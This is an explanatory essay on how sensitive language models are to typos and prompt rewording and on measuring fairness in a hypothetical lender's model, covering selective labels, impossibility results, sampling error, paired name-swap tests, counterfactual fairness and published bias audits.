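More reasoning does not reliably protect models from typos. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four reasoning benchmarks with a typo in 10% of the words. When the typos replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With high reasoning effort, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Romanou and colleagues, however, had found that step-by-step answers slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's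 average loss, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Adding filler words such as "um" had little effect on the four open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested. Their explanation is that typos break words into unusual fragments when software converts text into the units a model processes, while fillers leave other words intact. But some typos may have changed the questions. A typo in a number can change the right answer, and most failures on arithmetic problems involved numbers.

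*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did separate the effect of wording from random variation. It tested 25 models on judging texts instead of answering questions. Each model judged each item twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. The table shows how often each of three recent models gave the same verdict.

| Model | True or false, same prompt | True or false, reworded | Rating from 1 to 5, same prompt | Rating from 1 to 5, reworded |
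|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 91.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |

Beyond random variation, rewording reduced these models' agreement by 1.6 to 4.4 points on true-or-false verdicts and by 6.2 to 18 points on ratings of a summary's coherence. Much of the difference comes from the longer rating scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the average loss across models fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A lender might therefore get less stable results by asking a model for a risk rating from 1 to 5 than by asking it for a decision.

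Subtracting random variation can mislead when there is a lot of it. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating 67% of the time when the prompt was identical and 61.6% of the time when it was reworded. The 5.4-point gap looks small only because the ratings were already unstable on identical prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

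Neither study covers the newest commercial models, and *JudgeSense* includes no OpenAI model.

### Why some studies find paraphrases nearly harmless

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored answers using the probabilities the model assigned to the options. When another language model judged whether each written answer was right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

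A model's average score can stay stable across wordings even when its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked answers to 300 questions for Hua and colleagues and found that 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 templates and incorrectly under others.

The judging model may itself be sensitive to wording. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Five language models scored 0.89 over identical runs but about 0.40 on average across five wordings of the judging instructions. Human annotators who received the same reworded instructions scored 0.80. This is evidence that the rewordings kept the meaning, because a change in meaning should have changed people's judgements too. However, the researchers rescaled the human scores,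 so they may not be directly comparable with the models' scores.

The measured error rate also depends on the number of paraphrases tried. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) searches for worst cases with a model trained to write paraphrases that cause factual errors. On simple factual questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, a single paraphrase produced an error 9.8% of the time, and the worst-case error rate over several paraphrases of each question was 25.3%. Because the test started only from correct answers, repeating the original questions might also have produced some of these errors.

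### Making answers less sensitive

Developers can train models to answer more consistently when the wording changes. Training on many wordings at once pulls the weights in conflicting directions, and Sadrieh tested ways of resolving these conflicts. These methods nearly halved the variance across wordings of each example in models whose weights were all trained, with little loss of accuracy. Other training methods raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variance.

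A lender without access to the model's weights can change its prompts. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) cut the variation in scores on coding tasks by 40.7% by adding technical terms and explicit instructions to prompts. Some of their test prompts had added ambiguity or irrelevant background, so the result is not only about wording. The lender could also combine the answers to several wordings. Subasic and colleagues found that this made models used as judges much more consistent. Using five wordings for every application costs five times as much as using one, but their selective version cost about twice as much and kept 86% of the benefit.

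### What to report

A useful report needs several wordings, repeated runs, and the mean, spread and worst case. For the lender's language model, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose five wordings before seeing any results, and have people check that they mean the same. Test the lender's instructions separately from the applicants' text, because the lender can fix its own instructions but not how applicants write.
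2. Run 500 applications three times under each wording, which takes 7,500 queries.
3. Report the mean accuracy and the accuracy under each wording.
4. Report how often decisions differ between two runs of the same prompt and between two wordings. If these rates are 3% and 8%, rewording adds 5 percentage points.
5. Report the accuracy of the worst wording and the share of applications whose decision changed under at least one wording.

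The worst-case result means little unless the tester also reports how many wordings were tried. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing a decision, about 23% of applications would change under at least one of five rewordings, and 40% under at least one of ten. The tester should also avoid reporting only the result from the best wording. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who tried ten configurations and published the best one gained an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale from noise alone.

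A tester needs repeated runs to isolate the effect of wording, but they do little to make the estimate of average accuracy more precise. On MMLU, Messing found that a tester should add more questions first, then more wordings. A lender with a small budget could therefore repeat runs for only a random subset of applications.

If the model also writes reasons for its decisions, the tester should check whether individual facts match, as well as how similar the texts are overall. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two answers can look alike while differing in a number or a conclusion. For example, changing "debts take 34% of income" to "debts take 43% of income" could make a correct explanation to a refused applicant false.

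## Which fairness measures can be computed from a model's decisions?

A tester who knows each applicant's group and the model's decisions can compare approval rates between groups. Most other group measures also depend on which applicants would have repaid. The loan example is invented, so it can include these outcomes even for refused applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,600 | 400 |
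| Would repay | 1,000 | 200 |
| Approved | 1,000 | 200 |
| Approved, would repay | 800 | 160 |
| Approved, would default | 200 | 40 |
| Refused, would repay | 200 | 40 |
| Refused, would default | 400 | 160 |

### The measures on the loan model

Write $d=1$ if the model approves an applicant, $y=1$ if the applicant would repay, and $g$ for the applicant's group. Four rates within each group are enough to define the common measures:

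$$\text{approval rate}=P(d=1\mid g)\qquad \text{precision}=P(y=1\mid d=1,g)$$

$$\text{true-positive rate}=P(d=1\mid y=1,g)\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=P(d=1\mid y=0,g)$$

Demographic parity means equal approval rates across groups. A tester can measure departures from it with the demographic parity gap or the selection-rate ratio, which is the lower approval rate divided by the higher. Equal opportunity means equal true-positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Equalised odds also requires equal false-positive rates. Predictive parity means equal precision, so that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group.

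| Measure | Group A | Group B | Result | Data needed besides group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5 points | Decisions |
| Selection-rate ratio | 62.5% | 50% | 0.80 | Decisions |
| Equal true-positive rates | 0.80 | 0.80 | Met | Decisions, outcomes for all applicants |
| Equalised odds | 0.80 and 0.33 | 0.80 and 0.20 | Not met | Decisions, outcomes for all applicants |
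| Equal precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | Met | Decisions, outcomes for approved applicants |

A false positive here is a loan to someone who defaults, so the lender makes this mistake more often with group A. In criminal justice studies, "positive" usually means high risk, and a false positive harms the person labeled.

The gap and the ratio can lead to opposite conclusions. Under the US four-fifths rule, which comes from employment law, a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate (*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, 2026). The loan model only just complies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) and *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) instead treat the rule as a maximum gap of 0.2. A lender that approved 10% of one group and 4% of another would pass the gap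 test, with a gap of 6 points, but fail the ratio test, with a ratio of 0.4.

Neither number is enough to determine why approval rates differ. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that such measures can fail to separate bias from the influence of legitimate features. Suppose the loan model approves 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners in both groups. If about 71% of group A and 50% of group B are high earners, income accounts for the entire gap. The gap may still be unjustified, because incomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

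### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

In reality, the lender has repayment records only for the 1,200 people it approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes an example from a microlending company that D’Amour advised. When the machine-learning system disagreed with a loan officer, the company had a repayment record only if the officer had approved the loan, because applicants the officer refused never received one.

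The lender can still calculate approval rates and precision, but not true-positive rates, because it does not know how many refused applicants would have repaid. Leaving those applicants out does not help, because everyone who remains in the data got a loan. The true-positive rate is then always 100% in both groups, and the gap between them is zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this, and also proves that equal accuracy among approved applicants does not guarantee equal accuracy among all applicants.

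A tester who makes no assumptions about whether refused applicants would have repaid can only calculate a range for each group's true-positive rate. If none of group B's 200 refused applicants would have repaid, its rate is 160/160, or 100%. If all of them would have, the rate is 160/360, or 44%. For group A the range is 57% to 100%. The gap could therefore lie anywhere from 43 points in B's favour to 56 points in A's. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) includes a similar analysis of Dutch census data that lets the unseen outcomes take any value.

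Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version fits a model to approved applicants and applies it to refused ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) states the two assumptions this requires. The first is that, among applicants with the same recorded data, the decision is unrelated to whether they would repay. This may be false if a loan officer relies on an impression from an interview. The second is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A model with a fixed cut-off breaks this assumption because it never approves anyone below the cut-off.

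Errors in these predictions can create a gap or hide one. Suppose the lender predicts that 80 of group B's refused applicants would have repaid, when the true number is 40, and predicts correctly for group A. B's estimated true-positive rate drops from 160/200 to 160/240, and the lender sees a 13-point gap that does not exist. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion depends on each group's refusal rate as well as the size of the prediction error, so estimates are more prone to distortion for a group that the lender refuses more often.

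Coston and colleagues studied this problem using 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded 44.9% of them. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applications and 19.7% of funded loans. These figures imply that the bank funded about 41% of applications from those regions and 46% of the rest, although some applicants may have declined an offer. The researchers then simulated funding decisions and defaults from patterns in the real data, so they knew the outcome for every applicant. When they scored models only on funded applicants, they underestimated the difference in average predicted risk between regions. The simulated probabilities depended only on recorded data, so the simulation does not show how well reject inference works when loan officers use unrecorded information.

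An analyst can assume a limit on how much unrecorded factors matter, which is a weaker assumption than complete records but a stronger one than assuming nothing. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops this approach for credit scores and gives a range for a score's performance instead of a single figure.

The lender can also estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by approving some of them at random. Suppose it lends to 50 randomly chosen people from the 200 it would have refused in group B, and 10 repay. The estimated share of repayers among the 200 is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. This narrows the range for B's true-positive rate from 44–100% to about 71–88%, but 40 of the loans are not repaid.

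### Why the criteria conflict

Even with complete outcomes, the loan model could not meet every criterion at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with a single equation. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, which here is the share of applicants who would repay. In a group of $N$ applicants, the model approves $pN \times \text{TPR}$ people who repay and $(1-p)N \times \text{FPR}$ people who default, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The precision, PPV, fixes the ratio of approved defaulters to approved repayers at $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Rearranging gives:

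$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

$$\text{A: }\frac{0.625}{0.375}\cdot\frac{0.2}{0.8}\cdot 0.8=0.33\qquad\text{B: }\frac{0.5}{0.5}\cdot\frac{0.2}{0.8}\cdot 0.8=0.20$$

Precision and the true-positive rate are the same in both groups, so the difference in false-positive rates comes entirely from the base rates of 62.5% and 50%. Redesigning the model cannot remove this difference while precision stays at 0.8 and the true-positive rates stay equal. The false-positive rates would be equal if the base rates were equal, or if the model never approved a defaulter, which would make both rates zero.

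Equalising one measure between the groups therefore makes another unequal. Suppose the lender raises group B's false-positive rate to 0.33 and keeps its true-positive rate at 0.8. It then approves 160 repayers and about 67 defaulters in group B, so precision there falls to 0.71. To equalise approval rates instead, it must approve 250 people in group B. If 160 of them are repayers, as before, precision falls to 0.64 and the false-positive rate rises to 0.45.

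The equation explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk labels were equally precise for both groups. Both statements were true. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal true-positive rates, those base rates would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

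Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores among people with the positive outcome, and equal average scores among people with the negative one. Suppose a repayment score meets all three. Let $u$ be the average score of people who would repay and $v$ the average score of people who would default, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

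$$p\,u+(1-p)\,v=p$$

For group B this is $0.5u+0.5v=0.5$, so $v=1-u$. Substituting this into group A's equation, $0.625u+0.375v=0.625$, gives $u=1$ and $v=0$. Everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and imperfect scores could satisfy them.

The conflict appears in the loan model if every approved applicant gets a score of 0.8 and every refused applicant gets the actual repayment rate among refused members of their group, which is 0.33 in A and 0.20 in B. These scores are calibrated, but people who would default score 0.49 on average in group A and 0.32 in group B.

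Both proofs assume the recorded outcomes are correct. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as a future arrest, so if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers had found similar conflicts in educational and employment tests by the 1970s. They consider three conditions on a score: the two groups have the same score distribution, the same score distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same outcome rate at every score level. They prove that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can meet more than one of these conditions. The loan model is consistent with this result. Its true-positive rates and precision are equal across groups, but it fails the third condition because 33% of refused applicants in A would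 have repaid, compared with 20% in B.

Smola and Smola also prove that if the groups' data differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another. This is less alarming than it sounds because a criterion in this theorem can compare the groups' averages of almost any function of the applicants' features, and many such differences would not seem unfair to anyone.

### Choosing a measure or accepting a tolerance

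One response to these results is to choose the measure that fits the harm at stake. D'Amour points out that a default mostly hurts the lender, while a mistaken refusal mostly hurts the applicant. If mistaken refusals are the main concern, equal true-positive rates are a natural choice, and the loan model has them. If the concern is burdening people with debts they cannot repay, false-positive rates matter more, and group A is worse off. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or admissions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The choice is a value judgement, and Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that it should involve the people the model affects.

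Bell and colleagues also argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and might accept a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. If the lender approves 170 of group B's repayers and 57 of its defaulters, B's true-positive rate is 0.85, its false-positive rate is 0.29 and its precision is 0.75. All three are within about 5 points of A's values, even though the base rates differ by 12.5 points.

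The arithmetic does not guarantee that such a model exists. Of the 27 extra people approved in group B, 10 (37%) would repay, compared with 20% of all refused applicants in group B, so the model would have to rank refused applicants well enough to find these 27. The lender might also need a lower cut-off for group B, which would mean using the protected attribute in its decisions. In experiments on five real datasets, Bell and colleagues found models that approximately met several criteria at once. A limit on the number of loans or places sometimes made such models easier to find.

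Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that even approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Base rates 12.5 points apart can still be close enough to meet this requirement when the tolerance is 5 points. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the requirement approaches exactly equal base rates or perfect prediction.

A real model may also be much further from equality than the theorems require. Coston and colleagues searched among simple models that used only age and number of prior offences and performed about as well as COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the average COMPAS prediction was 0.174 higher for Black people than for white people. The smallest difference they found among the simple models was 0.044. A developer therefore cannot cite an impossibility theorem to excuse a particular gap without first looking for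 a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap.

### Sampling error

The loan model's ratio is exactly 0.80, so one decision can change the verdict. With 199 approvals in group B instead of 200, the ratio would be 0.796 and the model would fail. If the 2,000 applications are a random sample of the lender's applicants, the logarithm of the ratio has the standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r_A}{n_A r_A}+\frac{1-r_B}{n_B r_B}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.375}{1000}+\frac{0.5}{200}}=0.054$$

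where $r$ is a group's approval rate and $n$ its number of applicants. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of $\ln 0.80$ and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.89. The true ratio could be well below the four-fifths line or well above it. Even four times as many applications would only narrow the interval to between 0.76 and 0.84.

The same data show a 12.5-point gap in approval rates, with a 95% interval of 7.1 to 17.9 points. The interval excludes zero, so there is little doubt that the rates differ. Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing fixed thresholds with a significance test of whether the gap is zero. This reduces false alarms in small groups, but in very large samples it flags trivial differences as violations. With a million applicants in each group and approval rates near 50%, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be flagged. A tester can avoid this by comparing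 the whole interval with a limit chosen in advance and calling the result inconclusive if the interval includes the limit.

Measures that depend on outcomes are less precise because they use fewer people. Only 1,000 members of group A and 200 of group B would repay, so the zero gap in true-positive rates has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, even if the tester knows every outcome. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an auditor who adds cases until the evidence is strong enough to stop. For one model that met the equal true-positive-rate standard, this took an average of 2,711 cases with decisions alone and 1,060 with scores. Checking approval rates took far fewer. The score-based audit is somewhat less certain because it measures a proxy for the gap in decisions.

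Imprecise estimates become a serious problem when a tester looks for discrimination against people who share several characteristics, such as older women in group B. Checking sex, age and group separately could miss this discrimination, but combining them makes the groups smaller with each added attribute. Ferrara and colleagues' version of the COMPAS data has six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 combinations.

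The results for a small group must be extreme to count as evidence of a disadvantage. The loan model refuses 40% of all applicants, so the test finds that a group of ten is at a disadvantage only if the model refuses at least eight of them. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, the test cannot find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the model refuses every member.

For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method that treats all possible rates as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the observed counts and simulates the range of plausible gaps. If the loan model approves 8 of 20 older women in group B and 60% of everyone else, the gap is 20 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 38 points below everyone else's rate to slightly above it. In one small COMPAS group, a fixed limit of 10 points flagged a violation in roughly half of 20 random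 splits of the data, while the interval method found none in any split. The group was too small to reveal a moderate difference, so the interval method's consistent result didn't prove equal treatment. Testers should also report how many groups they checked, because testing 36 groups at the 5% significance level would produce about two false alarms on average even if no group had a real gap.

### When the lender has not recorded the group

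Without a record of each applicant's group, a tester cannot even compare approval rates between groups. The tester can infer the group from names or postcodes, but mistakes in the inference distort the comparison. Suppose there are 1,600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B, and an inference method correctly places 90% of group A and 70% of group B, with mistakes unrelated to the loan decisions. The inferred group B then contains 280 real members and 160 people from group A, and its approval rate is 54.5% instead of 50%. The inferred group A has an approval rate of 61.5%. The ratio of the two rates appears to be 0.89, well above four-fifths, because the mistakes have mixed the two groups.

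Mistakes that are related to the decisions can exaggerate the gap. This is a real risk here because the loan model itself uses postcodes. Suppose that, because of where they live, 80% of the 120 members of B whom the method places in A get loans, while 40% of the 160 members of A whom it places in B do. The apparent approval rates are then 66% for A and 38% for B, so the gap appears to be 28 points when it is actually 12.5. A tester who can obtain the true group for a random sample of applicants can measure both the mistakes and their relation to the decisions, then correct the estimate.

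If the lender recorded the group for a random half of applicants, the tester can estimate the ratio from that half without bias, but the interval widens to between 0.69 and 0.93. But applicants who choose to state their ethnicity are not a random sample, and their approval rates may differ from those of applicants who choose not to state it.

Missing group labels can also affect the choice of remedy. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) studies this by hiding 20% to 100% of the labels during model training and adjustment. The experiments use the complete labels for evaluation, which a tester in the field would not have.

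### When the auditor's sample differs from the real applicants

An outside auditor may not have the lender's file of applications and would then have to find or invent other applications. Using different applications can change the result even if the auditor knows every applicant's group. In the earlier income example, the loan model approved 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners, and half of group B were high earners. If 70% of the auditor's sample from group B were high earners, the group's measured approval rate would be 62% instead of 50%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 12.5 points to half a point.

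Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the error can be as large as the distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. In their realistic example, a model trained on Californian data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year had a demographic parity gap between men and women of 0.01 in California. When they audited it with data from other US states, the average error was about 0.13.

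The proposed remedy, P2NIA, requires the company's cooperation. The company runs the model on its own data and gives the auditor a disguised version that includes each person's group, outcome and decision. It disguises the data either by changing entries at random, at a rate the auditor knows and can correct for, or by generating synthetic people with similar statistics. On two datasets drawn from US census data, P2NIA estimated demographic parity much more accurately than a black-box audit did.

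The comparison favours P2NIA because the black-box auditor picked each feature at random from its possible values, without trying to create realistic people. The main results also use a weak privacy setting, where the random method would change only about one yes-or-no entry in 22,000. Stronger privacy made the estimates less accurate. The auditor must still trust the company not to falsify the data. A lender that uses P2NIA also cannot supply repayment outcomes for people it refused.

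## How do paired tests detect discrimination?

A gap between two groups' approval rates may come from differences in their incomes, debts or jobs. A paired test removes those differences. The tester submits the same application twice, changing only a protected attribute or a signal of it, such as the applicant's name, and compares the two outputs.

The lender's original loan model would always pass, because it receives neither the applicant's name nor their group. The test is more useful for the language model the lender is considering, if the applications that model reads include the applicant's name.

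### Correspondence studies of employers

The design comes from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent fictitious résumés in response to newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each résumé a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

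Field researchers usually vary the résumés they send and compare averages, because an employer might notice the same résumé under two names. A model that keeps no memory of earlier queries can judge the same application twice, with only the name changed. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that such a pair can show that the change caused a difference, but not why the model responded to it.

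### A test with 500 pairs

Suppose the tester submits each of 500 past applications twice, once under a name common in group A and once under a name common in group B.

| | B-name version approved | B-name version refused |
|---|---|---|
| A-name version approved | 285 | 35 |
| A-name version refused | 15 | 165 |

The model approves 320 of the A-name versions (64%) and 300 of the B-name versions (60%), a gap of 4 points. The gap comes entirely from the 50 discordant pairs, in which the model approves only one version. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even. With $b$ pairs favouring A and $c$ favouring B, the version that Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) use in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* is:

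$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|35-15|-1)^2}{50}=7.22$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 0.7% of the time, so the tester has good evidence that the name matters. The 95% interval for the gap is about 1.3 to 6.7 points. With 500 applicants from group A and 500 different applicants from group B, the margin of error would have been about 6 points either way, so the same gap would have been inconclusive.

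Some discordant pairs may be due to the model's randomness. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) therefore measures a noise floor, which is how often two runs of an identical prompt give different answers. If the lender's noise floor were 9%, a discordance rate of 10% would be unremarkable. The 35-to-15 split would still be evidence of an effect, because random changes favour neither name. But McNemar's test would not detect an effect in a 25-to-25 split, even if the name helped 25 applicants and hurt 25 others. A discordance rate well above the noise floor would reveal that effect.

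Group measures give different results from the paired test. The original loan model would pass the paired test with no discordant pairs, even though it has a 12.5-point gap in approval rates and only just meets the four-fifths rule. The language model fails the paired test, although the ratio of its two approval rates is 0.94, far above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

### What changing one attribute misses

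When a tester changes only an applicant's sex, the postcode and work history stay the same. Suppose women in the lender's area tend to have shorter work histories because more of them have taken time off to care for children. A model that penalises short work histories will refuse more women, but the test won't detect this because the model will treat both members of every pair alike.

One way to go beyond identical applications is to compare similar people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness as treating similar individuals similarly. Let $d(x,y)$ be the distance between two applicants for the purpose of the decision, and let $D$ be the difference between their probabilities of approval. For every two applicants, the model $M$ must satisfy

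$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y)$$

If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 5 percentage points. A fixed cut-off gives similar applicants on either side of it chances of 0 and 1, which violates this condition, so Dwork and colleagues allow partly random decisions. A paired test is the special case in which the tester sets the distance between two versions of an application to zero.

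The distance has to come from outside the model. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Someone has to judge, for example, whether ten years of continuous work is similar to eight years plus a two-year caring break, because querying the model cannot settle that question.

### Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group and everything that group membership affects had changed too. (A counterfactual explanation, which tells a refused applicant what change would have led to approval, is a different tool.) Let $\hat{Y}$ be the decision, $A$ the group, $X$ the other recorded features and $U$ the background factors that group membership does not affect. A model is counterfactually fair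 if, for every decision $y$ and every alternative group $a'$,

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)=P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\big)$$

The arrow means setting the group to a given value and letting the consequences follow. Take a refused applicant from group B who earns 38,000, and suppose that belonging to group B lowers a person's income by 4,000. The calculation has three steps:

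1. Infer the background factors from the applicant's actual data. Here they imply an income of 42,000 without the group's effect.
2. Set the group to A.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group, including income and the debt-to-income ratio, and submit the new application.

If the model approves the new application, the model is not counterfactually fair to this applicant, even though changing the group alone would have left the decision the same.

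The final query needs only black-box access, but the figure of 4,000 has to come from a causal model, a set of equations for how each characteristic affects the others. The lender's records might show that members of group B earn 4,000 less on average. This could be because of pay discrimination or because the group's members in this region happen to be younger. In the second case, changing the group would leave the income at 38,000, and the same loan model would pass. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) treats the definition as relative to a true causal model that analysts try to approximate. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider.

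Paired tests and counterfactual fairness can give opposite results. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone would pass a paired test on race, yet it would overcharge that group. In a linear version of the example, a price based on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because the race term removes the part of the colour preference that is unrelated to driving. But it would fail the paired test, because changing race alone changes the price.

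A tester who assumes a causal structure can separate the routes by which an attribute affects a decision. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated 60,884 résumés from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and addresses vary with gender, race and age roughly as they do in reality. They estimated how much of the gap in a model's scores between groups came from qualifications, how much from names and addresses, and how much from neither. In 6 of 120 cases, direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled, so a tester comparing only total scores would have found no problem. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias of known size.

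### Audits in hiring, lending and medicine

Gao and colleagues asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers and decide whether to call a candidate back. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The 13 models from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the later models tested for gender bias also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender. Only one of the models dates from 2023, so the study is weak evidence about 2023 models in general.

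*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) audited four models' mortgage decisions using 8,373 pairs built from real US applications. In each pair, one version kept the original neighbourhood's minority percentage and relative income, while the other used the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Llama 3.1 8B put minority neighbourhoods at a disadvantage. For applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often.

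The fourth, Mistral 7B, showed almost no gap in decisions. But when it refused both versions, it generally gave more reasons for refusing the one from the minority neighbourhood, which could leave an applicant with more to fix before reapplying. Telling the models to ignore neighbourhood demographics did not consistently reduce the disparities. The audit covers only small models, and only applications that real lenders had refused. Its prompts stated the minority percentage, so a model given only a postcode might behave differently.

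In medicine, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on written cases of patients in pain, varying race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Their data rule out average differences of more than one point on a 0-to-10 scale of pain severity. The evidence on opioids is less precise, and their first experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

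Other medical audits have found large effects. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. This result is compatible with the previous audit's, because the two studies examined different characteristics and decisions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, conflicts more directly with the previous audit, because it found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication.

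### Why the results disagree

The direction of an effect can depend on which decision the tester asks the model to make. Keita and colleagues gave five models 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whereas most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested called women back more often than men. Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic". In a smaller experiment with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

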